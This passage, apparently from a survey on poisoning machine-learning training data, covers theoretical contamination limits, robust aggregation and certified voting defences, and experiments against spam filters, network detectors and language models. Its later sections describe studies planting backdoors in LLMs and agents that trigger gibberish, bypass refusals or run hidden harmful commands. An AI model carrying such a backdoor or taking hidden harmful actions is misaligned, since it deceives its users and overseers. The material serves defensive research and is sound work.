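Prediction with expert advice, which Barreno and colleagues suggest as a defence against an attacker who controls all the training data, seems to contradict the proof. Its guarantee holds whatever sequence of messages and labels the attacker chooses. The learner starts by giving each of its M experts a weight of 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. A message arrives, and each expert predicts its label.
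2. The learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to the expert's weight, and repeats its prediction.
3. The true label arrives.
4. The learner multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a fixed factor below 1.

With three experts and a factor of ½, if two experts are wrong in the first round, their weights fall to ½ each while the third stays at 1. In the next round, the learner follows the third expert with probability ½. In the simplest version of the method, which the survey *Online Learning* (2018) sets out, the learner takes the side with more total weight instead of choosing at random.

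The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a short proof that the random version works. Write the factor as 1 − ε. If the learner has probability q of being wrong in some round, then a share q of the total weight belongs to experts that are wrong, and step 4 multiplies the total by 1 − εq. Expected errors therefore keep shrinking the total. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which is (1 − ε)ᴮ after that expert has made B errors. Comparing the two gives, for small ε,

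expected errors ≤ (1 + ε)B + (ln M)/ε

This argument does not depend on where the messages and labels come from. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) also make no assumptions about how the sequence arises, and they measure the learner by its expected regret.

A finer analysis gives a better bound. When the factor is e^(−η), the general result in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) limits the regret after T rounds to

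(ln M)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to abandon bad experts. A large η makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to single errors. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln M / T), and the bound becomes

√((T/2) ln M)

*Streaming Algorithms for Learning with Experts* (2023) gives the same bound as an average per round, and describes its constant as tight. With T = 10,000 rounds and M = 10 experts, η is about 0.043, so an expert loses about 4% of its weight for each error. Each term of the bound is then about 54, so the learner can expect at most about 107 more errors than the best expert. If the best expert is wrong on 500 messages, the learner can expect at most about 607 errors. With 1,000 experts instead of ten, the regret bound would rise only to 186.

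Step 3 of the two-worlds proof does not hold for this method. In the first round, the learner behaves identically in both worlds, and its probabilities of error add up to 1 as before. Then the learner receives the true label, which is "spam" in one world and "legitimate" in the other, and the weights begin to differ. The true labels are a trusted reference that the learner receives a little at a time. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can get them, for example by classifying messages by hand or observing the messages' effects on a test system. The attacker in their game can choose which messages arrive, and therefore their true labels, but cannot falsify those labels afterwards.

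The fully informed insider can lie about the labels. Suppose one of the ten experts is always right, another is always wrong, and the insider reverses every label before the learner receives it. The expert that is always wrong now appears perfect. The bound still holds for the false labels, so the learner will disagree with them at most about 107 times in 10,000 rounds, on average. But it is right only when it disagrees with them, so on average it will get at least about 9,893 messages wrong while its records show an error rate of about 1%.

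The learner also has to keep its next random choice secret. Suppose one expert always predicts "spam", another always predicts "legitimate", and the attacker knows which one the learner will follow. The attacker can send legitimate mail whenever the learner is about to answer "spam", and spam otherwise, so the learner is wrong in all 10,000 rounds. One of the two experts must be right at least half the time, so the regret is at least 5,000, even though every label is true. An omniscient attacker who knows these choices in advance can therefore defeat the method by controlling only the messages.

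Even when the labels are true and the choices are secret, the bound guarantees little if every expert is bad. An insider who can edit the experts can make them all give the same wrong answer, and then no weighting of them can produce the right one. The provider could add two experts, one that always predicts "spam" and one that always predicts "legitimate". At least one of them is right at least half the time, which limits the expected errors to about 5,111, slightly more than random guessing would produce.

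The method is much more useful against someone who can corrupt some of the experts but not all of them. Nelson allows for experts whose advice is adversarial. If an insider rewrites nine of the ten, the learner can still expect to make at most about 107 more errors than the tenth. Nelson had earlier helped build a virus detector in which one program flagged suspicious emails and a second decided which of those were viruses, so a virus needed to evade only one of them. He later thought it would have been better to treat the detectors as experts and combine their predictions. He left open how to design a set of experts that is hard to attack as a group.

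## How much control can a learner tolerate?

A learner can cope with an attacker who controls part of its training data, but the tolerable share is often much smaller than half. That share depends on how accurate the learner must be, whether the attacker can choose which messages to corrupt, and whether the attacker knows what the learner must classify next. In all the results below, the attacker may know a great deal but cannot change the training program or the finished model.

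### Why one half is a barrier

Suppose a mail provider collects 1,000 honest training messages. An attacker copies each one, reverses its label and adds the copy to the training set, which now contains every message twice, once as spam and once as legitimate. If every honest label had been reversed, the same attack would have produced the same 2,000 messages. The learner has no way to distinguish the two cases, so by the two-worlds proof it cannot guarantee an error rate below one half. An attacker with more than half the data can do the same and use the surplus to add more contradictory pairs.

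Below one half, honest labels outnumber false ones, and that is enough if the false labels fall at random. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why. If chance reverses each label with probability η, a rule whose true error rate is e disagrees with the labels it sees at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)e

When some labels are reversed at random, the most accurate rule still disagrees with the fewest labels. If 40% of labels are false, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of them and a rule with a 10% error rate disagrees with 42%. The learner needs many examples to detect such a small difference, but it can succeed at any noise rate below one half. The same is true if chance picks which labels an attacker may reverse and the attacker decides whether to reverse each one.

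### Concentrating the attack on rare messages

An attacker who can also choose the messages needs a much smaller share, because they can put all their false examples in one place. In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied "malicious noise", in which the attacker may replace each training example, with independent probability η, by any message and label they like. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if the contamination rate is

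ε/(1 + ε) or more

For ε = 0.1 the limit is about 9%, and for ε = 0.01 it is about 1%. Leslie Valiant, who introduced this kind of noise in 1985, had already suspected that learning might be possible only at very low error rates, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts.

Diochnos gives a short proof with only two distinct messages. Suppose 90% of mail reads "Lunch on Friday?", which is certainly legitimate, and 10% reads "Invoice attached", which might be legitimate or spam. A filter with an error rate below 10% has to get the invoice right. Out of 100 honest training messages, about ten are invoices. The attacker adds ten more with the wrong label, so the training set contains ten invoices marked "spam" and ten marked "legitimate", whichever label is correct. The attacker has supplied 10 of the 110 messages, or 9.1%. In general,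 the false invoices equal the honest ones in number when η = (1 − η)ε, which gives the limit above.

The same result shows that, at a contamination rate of η, a filter that always gives the same answer to the same message can guarantee an error rate of about η/(1 − η) at best. This reaches 50% when the attacker controls a third of the data.

A filter can do better by tossing a coin for each invoice, because it then gets half of them right in either world. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that randomised answers halve the best possible error, to

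½ × η/(1 − η)

A learner with a target error of 10% can then tolerate a contamination rate of up to one sixth, or 16.7%, and the error reaches 50% when the attacker controls half the data. Mathematicians had known since 1999 that no learner could beat this bound, but they did not know whether one could reach it from a reasonable number of examples until Blanc's method did so. He also shows that the coin matters only when single messages make up a noticeable share of the data. If every message is rare, a filter with fixed answers can do about as well.

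In the malicious-noise model, chance decides which examples the attacker may replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a model in which the attacker sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to replace. This attacker can remove honest evidence as well as add false evidence. If ten of 100 messages are invoices, reversing the labels on five of them leaves five invoices with each label, so control of 5% of the data is enough to force a 10% error. Against this attacker, the best guarantee for a filter with fixed answers is an error rate of about 2η, where η is the share of the data the attacker controls.

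Blanc lowers this to 1.5η with randomised answers, and to η for a learner that knows how common each kind of message is. The learner can learn this from a large enough sample of trustworthy messages, even unlabelled ones.

These limits ignore computing time. If the learner has to run reasonably fast and knows how common each kind of message is, seeing the data first can help an attacker by far more than a factor of two. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct learning problems in which a fast learner can tolerate malicious noise at some rate η, but no fast learner reaches even 51% accuracy against an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt at a thousandth of that rate. They can make the ratio between the two rates as large as they like.

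### Averages and medians

Many learning methods calculate averages, and a single false value can move an average any distance. If 99 messages have a score of 1 and an attacker adds one with a score of 1,001, the average rises from 1 to 11. A score of 10,001 would raise it to 101.

The median, the middle value when all the scores are in order, stays at 1 in both cases. If the attacker supplies fewer than half the values, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest values, because there are too few false values to fill either half of the list. Once the attacker supplies more than half, they can set the median to any value.

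A defence may fail even when its output stays within the range of the honest values. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two false ones, −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. A learner that uses the sign to decide which way to adjust its parameters would therefore move in the wrong direction.

### Dragging an anomaly detector

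A learner can also limit the damage to an average by rejecting extreme values. Kloft and Laskov study the kind of detector that Nelson analysed, which accepts and learns from only those points within a fixed radius of its average. The attacker wants it to accept a particular point outside the radius. They know the algorithm, the training data and the average at every moment, since they can eavesdrop on the same traffic. However, they can only add points.

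The best attack is to submit a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. Accepting this point moves the detector's average slightly towards the target. The attacker then submits another point at the new edge, and continues until the accepted region includes the target.

How far an attacker can move the detector's average depends on how much data the detector keeps. If it keeps all its data, Nelson's exponential protection applies, and i attack points added to n initial points move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it keeps only a fixed amount of data so that it can adapt to legitimate changes in traffic, each new point always has weight 1/n, and i attack points move the average by exactly i/n radii.

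This second formula applies to a detector that stores only the running average. Discarding a random old point gives the same result on average, and discarding the oldest is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point nearest to the new one, which should preserve variety in the data. In simulations the average still moved at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more features.

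In both of these cases the attacker supplies every new point. Suppose instead that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from honest traffic otherwise. If the average has moved by D radii, the attacker's points push it forward by ν/n per step in expectation, and honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the average by only about 0.053 radii.

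If a detector has n = 1,000 and the target lies three radii from the average, the average must move two radii before the detector accepts the target.

| Data kept | Attacker's share of new points | Shift in radii | New points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | All | At most ln(1 + i/n) | At least 6,390 |
| Fixed amount | All | i/n | 2,000 |
| Fixed amount | ν | At most ν/(1 − ν) in expectation | No number is enough unless ν is above 2/3 |

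At exactly ν = 2/3, the expected shift approaches two radii but never reaches it. At ν = 0.7, the expected shift reaches two radii after about 6,500 new points, about 4,500 of them from the attacker.

The limit on the shift depends on the assumptions that honest traffic does not change over time, that its average is the detector's starting point, and that all of it lies within the original radius. It also depends on the detector accepting every honest point, however far the detector's average has moved, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". A detector whose average had moved by nearly two radii would reject most honest traffic, and the attacker's share of the accepted data would rise towards 100%. The figure of two thirds therefore makes the detector look safer than it is.

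They remove the assumption by adding an alarm. If the detector starts to reject more than a share α of honest traffic, it stops learning and goes back to a safe earlier state. The expected shift is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. But the alarm needs two trusted references, honest traffic for measuring α and an earlier state that the attacker cannot alter.

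Kloft and Laskov tested these results on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. When the attacker supplied all the new data, every attack succeeded after a number of overwrites equal to at most 35% of the detector's initial points. When the attacker supplied only a share of the new data, the share needed, calculated from the formula, was between 5.5% and 15.2%, depending on the type of attack. These shares are far below two thirds because the real attacks lay close to the boundary, at most 0.18 radii outside it. For one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulation succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. The match is close, but it comes from a single attack on recorded traffic. Kloft and Laskov think that even these shares would be hard to reach on a busy website. Reaching them would be much easier on a quiet site.

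### Dishonest workers in shared training

Large models often train on many machines at once. Each machine, or worker, uses its own data to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model's parameters. A server averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters. Computer scientists call a worker "Byzantine" if it may send anything. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that averaging, or any other fixed weighted sum, fails against even one such worker. An attacker who controls one worker and knows what the others have sent can choose any total and calculate the one vector that produces it.

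The replacement, Krum, chooses one worker's gradient instead of combining all the gradients. If at most f of the n workers are Byzantine, the server ignores the f + 1 gradients farthest from each gradient it considers.

The server adds up the squared distances to the rest and uses the gradient with the smallest total. Blanchard and colleagues prove that this works even if the Byzantine workers are omniscient and cooperate, provided that

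2f + 2 < n

Krum tolerates up to 48 Byzantine workers out of 100. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to the rule that lets it tolerate any number below half of the workers.

Suppose seven workers each send one number, and two of them are Byzantine. The five honest workers send −1, 0, 1.1, 2 and 2.9, which average 1. If the Byzantine workers both send −50, the average of all seven falls to about −13.6. Krum ignores the two outliers and picks 1.1.

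A subtler attack, described in *Fall of Empires*, succeeds. The Byzantine workers calculate the honest average and send a small negative multiple of it. If both send −0.1 in this example, their numbers are identical and close to the honest 0 and −1. Each has a total squared distance of 0.82 to its three nearest numbers, compared with 1.02 for the best honest number, 0. Krum therefore picks −0.1, and the model moves in the wrong direction. A plain average would have given about 0.69, which has the right sign.

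This doesn't contradict the proof, which also assumes that the honest gradients vary little compared with their average size. The honest numbers in the example range from −1 to 2.9, so they break this assumption. Limiting the number of attackers is not enough if the honest gradients vary so much that an attacker can hide a false one among them.

In 2018, two of Krum's designers pointed out another weakness, which arises because a gradient may have millions of components. If a gradient has a million components, and honest workers typically differ from their average by about 1 in each, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2 million. An attacker can add 900 to one component of the honest average and send the result, which has a squared distance of only about 1.81 million from each honest gradient. Krum ranks this gradient above the honest ones, although one of its components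 is badly wrong.

The guarantees also weaken as the attackers approach one half. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version of Krum whose squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients, where

κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f))

With 100 workers, κ is 6.75 for ten attackers and 153 for 49.

### Certificates from voting

The limits so far describe a learner's overall error. A certificate instead proves that a single prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated limit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) produces certificates against poisoning by dividing the training data into separate parts, with a fixed rule that assigns each example according to its content. The learner trains one classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

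Suppose 100 filters vote on a message, 70 for "spam" and 30 for "legitimate". Each filter that switches from spam to legitimate reduces the lead of 40 by two, so 19 switches leave the vote at 51 to 49 and 20 produce a tie. The certificate covers 20 added or removed examples if ties count as spam, and 19 if they count as legitimate. If altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, the guarantee covers half as many alterations.

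The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the data, the dividing rule and every classifier, because the calculation already assumes that each false example changes a vote. However, it depends on the program that divides the data and counts the votes working correctly. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may have been wrong from the start.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. These are about 0.8% of MNIST's 60,000 training images and 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000. Photographs are harder to learn, so each classifier needs more of them, and the training data has to be split into fewer parts.

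*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is unavoidable. The conjecture is that if a learner needs at least m clean examples to be accurate, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/m poisoned ones. With N = 50,000 and m = 1,000, that is about 50 poisoned examples. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each part uses the most data-efficient learner available.

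Voting also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided the attacker's trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the certificates to networks of linked records and allows for some records the defender knows are clean.

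The assumption that one false example always changes a vote is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many reversed labels each classifier can withstand. Suppose ten filters vote 7 to 3 for "spam" and ties count as spam. The attacker has to change three votes, so the older method, which assumes one reversed label changes a vote, certifies the result against two reversed labels. If changing each of the seven filters' votes takes at least 30 reversed labels, the attacker needs at least 90, and the result is certified against 89.

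On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this extra information withstood up to 26.5% more reversed labels, at the median, than 1,000 parts without it. Using ten parts also means training far fewer classifiers. The main results apply only to idealised, infinitely wide neural networks and attackers who change labels but not images.

### When the attacker knows the target

An attacker may care about only one message, and may know which one before poisoning the data. Suppose a provider has 1,000 training messages, 100 from each of ten unrelated senders, and each sender's mail is either all spam or all legitimate. Reversing 50 of one sender's labels makes that sender's messages look equally likely to be spam or legitimate. An attacker who doesn't know who will write next can spoil the filter for only one sender, or 10% of mail. An attacker who does know can reverse 50 of the right sender's labels every time,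 so the filter can do no better than guess at random on any message. The attacker controls 5% of the data in both cases, so the difference in damage comes entirely from knowing who will write next.

The number of senders matters here because the learner has to learn about each one separately. The general measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the learner's possible rules can label in every combination. In this example, d is ten. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that if at least one of the possible rules is perfect, the best achievable error against a targeted attack grows in proportion to dη. Without a known target, the best achievable error is roughly η to 2η, whatever the value of d.

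The learner that achieves this also divides the data and takes a vote. It uses about 7ηn parts, so with 100,000 examples and a contamination rate of 0.1% it trains 700 classifiers on about 143 examples each. The attacker can change 100 examples and so spoil at most 100 classifiers. The vote is wrong only if at least 250 of the 700 would have been wrong without the attack. The method makes no random choices, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing how it works.

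Real problems rarely have a perfect rule. If the best rule has an error rate of OPT, Hanneke and colleagues show that a targeted attack can raise the error rate of any learner that makes no random choices to at least about twice OPT. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that a randomised learner can keep its error within about √(dη) of OPT, and that no learner can do substantially better. When η is small, this guarantee is much weaker than dη. For example, if d = 1 and η = 1%, the extra error is about 10 percentage points instead of 1, ignoring constants.

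Chornomaz and colleagues also found that these random choices don't have to be secret. For every learner that relies on secret random choices, they constructed another that does equally well when the attacker sees its choices before poisoning the data. Prediction with expert advice is different because the attacker can choose each new message after seeing what the learner is about to answer. In targeted poisoning, the distribution of messages is already fixed when the learner makes its random choices, and the attacker can alter only part of the sample.

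### When most of the data is false

If more than half the data is false, a learner usually can't identify the right answer, but it may be able to narrow down the possibilities. Suppose a quarter of the data is honest and forms a single cluster. The attacker can use the other three quarters to build three equally plausible clusters. The learner can't tell which of the four is real, but it can list them all. Charikar and colleagues call this list-decodable learning, which guarantees that at least one answer on the list is close to the truth.

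The list of candidate answers can be short because false points that resemble the honest ones can't bias the answer much, while false points that differ a lot form separate clusters. Each convincing cluster needs about as many points as the honest one, so if a share α of the data is honest, the data can contain only about 1/α such clusters. *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (2025) achieves a list of about this length for regression, in which the learner predicts a number instead of a class.

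A few trusted examples can then pick the right answer from the list, as the provider's own labels did for candidate filters. Conversely, a learner that needs only k trusted examples can make such a list by repeatedly drawing k examples at random from the untrusted data and computing an answer from each draw. A draw contains only honest examples with probability about αᵏ, so a list of roughly (1/α)ᵏ answers will probably include a good one. With α = ¼ and k = 3, that is about 64 answers.

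Short lists have a cost in accuracy. When the task is to estimate the average of data with many features, a list of about 1/α answers may contain nothing very close to the true average. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can contain an answer within any chosen distance ε. They assume that the honest data follows a bell curve with a known spread. The list then needs a length L of about

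exp(log²(1/α)/ε²)

apart from a constant in the exponent, and no method can make do with a substantially shorter one. The length doesn't depend on the number of features.

The number of trusted examples needed to choose from this list grows only in proportion to log L/ε², so it doesn't depend on the number of features either. A learner using only trusted data would need more of it for every added feature. But the defender also needs a very large amount of untrusted data, and a known share of it must still be honest.

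## How much do knowledge and access help attackers in experiments?

In experiments, attackers who know more can usually do the same damage with less tampering, but they have still needed some ability to tamper. Knowledge matters less for planting a simple backdoor in a language model, because a few hundred documents written without seeing the model can be enough.

### Guessing the words in somebody's mail

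The ideal dictionary attack on SpamBayes would use messages containing every word the victim might receive. Nobody can write such a message, so Nelson simulated the attack and compared it with attacks that used three real word lists. The victim's inbox held 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker added 101 more, about 1% of the training set.

| Word list | Number of words | Legitimate mail misclassified |
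|---|---|---|
| Every possible word | Unlimited | 96% |
| Common Usenet words, long list | 90,000 | 37% |
| Common Usenet words, short list | 25,000 | 19% |
| English dictionary | 98,568 | 18% |

Users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, wrote with slang and misspellings that also appear in email but not in a dictionary. The short list of Usenet words therefore did as much damage as a dictionary about four times as long.

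The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the text, because each attack message was very long. When the attacker supplied 2% of the messages, those built from the dictionary together contained seven times as many words as the whole original inbox, and those built from the short Usenet list contained 1.8 times as many.

An attack on a single email isolates the effect of knowledge better. Suppose a company wants a rival's bid for a contract to land in the customer's spam folder, and can guess some of the bid's words. Barreno and colleagues kept the attack at 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages and varied only the share of those words that the attacker knew. They repeated the test with the screen that rejects harmful training messages.

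| Share of the words known | Targets still classified as legitimate | The same, with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Most of the benefit came from knowing the first half of the words. Knowing the rest mainly increased the filter's confidence in the wrong classification. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", gave that label to 71% of the targets when the attacker knew half the words, and labelled 86% of them spam when the attacker knew them all.

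The screen rejected every dictionary message, whichever list the attacker used. Against the attack on a single email, it caught 7% of the attacker's messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the email's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Better-informed attackers were easier to catch, probably because their messages shared more words with the screen's test mail, but they still succeeded most of the time. The screen also rejected about 3% of honest messages. With no attack, it lowered the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised from 97% to 95%, and raised the share of spam that it recognised from 80% to 87%.

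### Hiding a flood of network traffic

Nelson's other study examined a detector that looks for unusual traffic on Abilene, a backbone network across the United States. The detector learns how traffic on the network's links normally rises and falls together, and raises an alarm when traffic departs from that pattern. The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack that floods one route with traffic. While the detector is still learning, they add traffic to that route so that large swings there come to look normal.

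Nelson compared three attackers who could all add traffic but had different information:

- The uninformed attacker added traffic at random.
- The locally informed attacker could see the current traffic on the one link where they added their own.
- The globally informed attacker could see the traffic on every link, including future traffic.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When poisoning raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% of the locally informed attacker's floods and 38% of the globally informed attacker's. The uninformed attacker did the least damage. Seeing a single link therefore produced about 70% of the increase in missed floods that seeing the whole network did. This matters because Huang and colleagues consider global information impossible to get in practice and included it only to find the limits of the attack.

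Attackers could also poison the detector gradually. It retrained every week, after discarding any traffic it had flagged as abnormal. To make it miss half of all floods, an attacker who poisoned a single week had to add about 18% to the average traffic. An attacker who increased the traffic by 5% a week got the same result in three weeks. If that growth compounds, it comes to about 16%, so the gradual attack needed only slightly less added traffic. But it was better concealed, because the detector discarded only about 5% of the added traffic each week. When the attacker increased traffic by 15% a week, the detector discarded much more at first, but within a month the poisoning had reduced the share it discarded to the level seen in the slower attacks.

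Nelson ran these longer tests on simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often worked badly even without an attack.

As a defence, Nelson and his collaborators built Antidote, a detector whose calculations depend less on extreme values. It was almost as accurate as the original detector on clean data, and it missed about half as many floods under the same amount of locally informed poisoning. After ten weeks of 2% growth, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of floods, while the original missed more than 50%.

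The globally informed attack was the strongest against the original detector but the weakest against Antidote. Nelson had designed it around the original detector's calculations, so this attacker knew everything about the traffic but was attacking the wrong algorithm. He did not determine what the worst attack on Antidote would be, and an attacker who adapted to it might do better than these results suggest.

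### Reversing labels at Sandia

In *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* (2017), Philip Kegelmeyer of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, studied attackers who can reverse labels in the training data. The experiment used 500 product inspection records, each labelled "pass" or "fail". The learner trained many decision trees, each of which classifies a product through a series of questions about it, and combined their votes.

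Kegelmeyer measured accuracy both on separate data with correct labels and by cross-validation, a standard check that a defender can run without extra data. In cross-validation, the defender holds back part of the training set, trains the model on the rest, tests it on the part held back, and repeats this with different parts.

An attacker who reversed labels at random had to corrupt nearly 200 of the 500 before accuracy on the separate data fell noticeably. The defender also had plenty of warning, because the cross-validation score fell steadily from the start.

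A slightly better attacker sorted the products into groups of similar ones and reversed all the labels in one group before starting on the next. With 100 labels reversed, the model's real accuracy fell to about 60%, while cross-validation still estimated it at about 90%. This attacker needed to see the training data but not the model.

Cross-validation fails here because the labels held back for testing are corrupted in the same way as the training labels. A label reversed at random usually disagrees with the labels of similar products, so the model's prediction doesn't match it and the score drops. When the attacker reverses a whole group, the false labels agree with one another, and a model that has learned them scores well. To detect the attack, the defender would have needed some labels that the attacker had not altered.

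Slides from an earlier stage of the project, Kegelmeyer (2014), *Counter Adversarial Data Analytics (CADA)*, describe the project as a study of "well-prepared or insider adversaries". They report another informed attack that lowered accuracy faster with fewer reversed labels. They also report that half-hearted tampering could help defenders, and that a method combining several measures of how unusual each example is could find and correct some of the false labels.

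### A near-constant number of documents

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web (pretraining), and then on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning). Researchers studying the poisoning of pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They used a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

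The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the standard amount of training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

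These results are a problem for threat models that state the attacker's power as a percentage of the training data. If 250 documents are enough at any model size, adding data doesn't protect against the attack, and it gives the attacker more places to put the documents. A developer who assumed that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data might conclude that larger models are safer, because the amount required would grow with the training data. For the largest model, it would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length. A developer who accepted a contamination rate of 0.001% as negligible would allow about 1,550 poisoned documents into that model's data, six times as many as the attack needed.

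The results are consistent with the theoretical limits on contamination, which concern a learner's error over all the inputs it normally receives. A trigger phrase almost never appears in honest text, so few or no honest examples contradict the poisoned ones, and a model can learn the backdoor without doing worse on anything else. The percentage of poisoned data is still a useful measure when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes recent work that treats this percentage as one of the quantities that determine a model's overall loss.

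### When the number is not enough

Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic fine-tuning. Studies published in 2026 looked at more complicated behaviour in agents, language models that can take actions such as running commands on a computer.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made the agent take a hidden harmful action alongside the one its user had asked for. Fine-tuning never implanted the backdoor with 750 or fewer poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but often did from about 1,000. This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied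 only fourfold. It also shows that 250 poisoned examples are not enough in every case.

The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successfully poisoned models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 took the harmful action on at most 2% of requests that lacked the trigger. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 did. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs clean data as well.

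In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models into agents on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. They counted an attack as successful on a request if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded at any of the three model sizes tested. With 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents, it succeeded on 92.7% of requests to the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, when the trigger appeared naturally in the victim's own requests. The success rate was 10.5% for an unusual trigger that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it.

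Some of these results cast doubt on the idea that complicated behaviour takes the same number of documents at every model size. Hu and colleagues added 50,000 documents with the unusual trigger to the training text of three models, scaling the total amount of text to each model's size. The attack succeeded on 0.6% of requests to the smallest model, 20.8% to the middle one and 0.8% to the largest. They trained each model only once, and repeated runs in their main experiment varied widely, so we can't tell from these figures whether the number of such documents or their share of the training text matters more.

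Neither measure is enough to explain a result from Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on Michael's lists alone did not have this effect.

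Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example comes from Michael, nothing in the training data ties the hidden trait to his name rather than to the task of continuing a list. Adding clean examples of the same task, without the name or the trait, makes the name the better explanation for the trait. When they kept the training set at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were poisoned. More poison can therefore weaken a backdoor, which cannot be explained by a limit on either the number or the share of poisoned examples.

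A threat model for a language model should therefore specify the number of poisoned examples, the amount and kind of clean data around them, and the behaviour the attacker wants, because a single percentage leaves out most of this.

### How far knowledge replaces control

Knowledge saves an attacker effort when it shows them where a small change will do the most harm. At Sandia, it halved the number of labels the attacker had to reverse and greatly increased the damage. But all of these attackers could already get something into the training data, and without that access their knowledge would not have let them poison anything.

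The kind of access matters as well as the amount. Nelson tested harmless-looking messages that carried the same headers as the attacker's later spam. When users labelled these messages as legitimate and they made up 1% of the training set, the filter missed more than 80% of the attacker's spam, up from about 10%. When users labelled them as spam, the attack mainly affected the filtering of other people's spam, where the error rate rose to only about 15%.

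Control can more easily make up for a lack of knowledge. In Hu and colleagues' study, the attacker succeeded by writing 0.1% of the pretraining text, without knowing the model's design, the rest of its training data or how the developer would fine-tune it.

### From the laboratory to real systems

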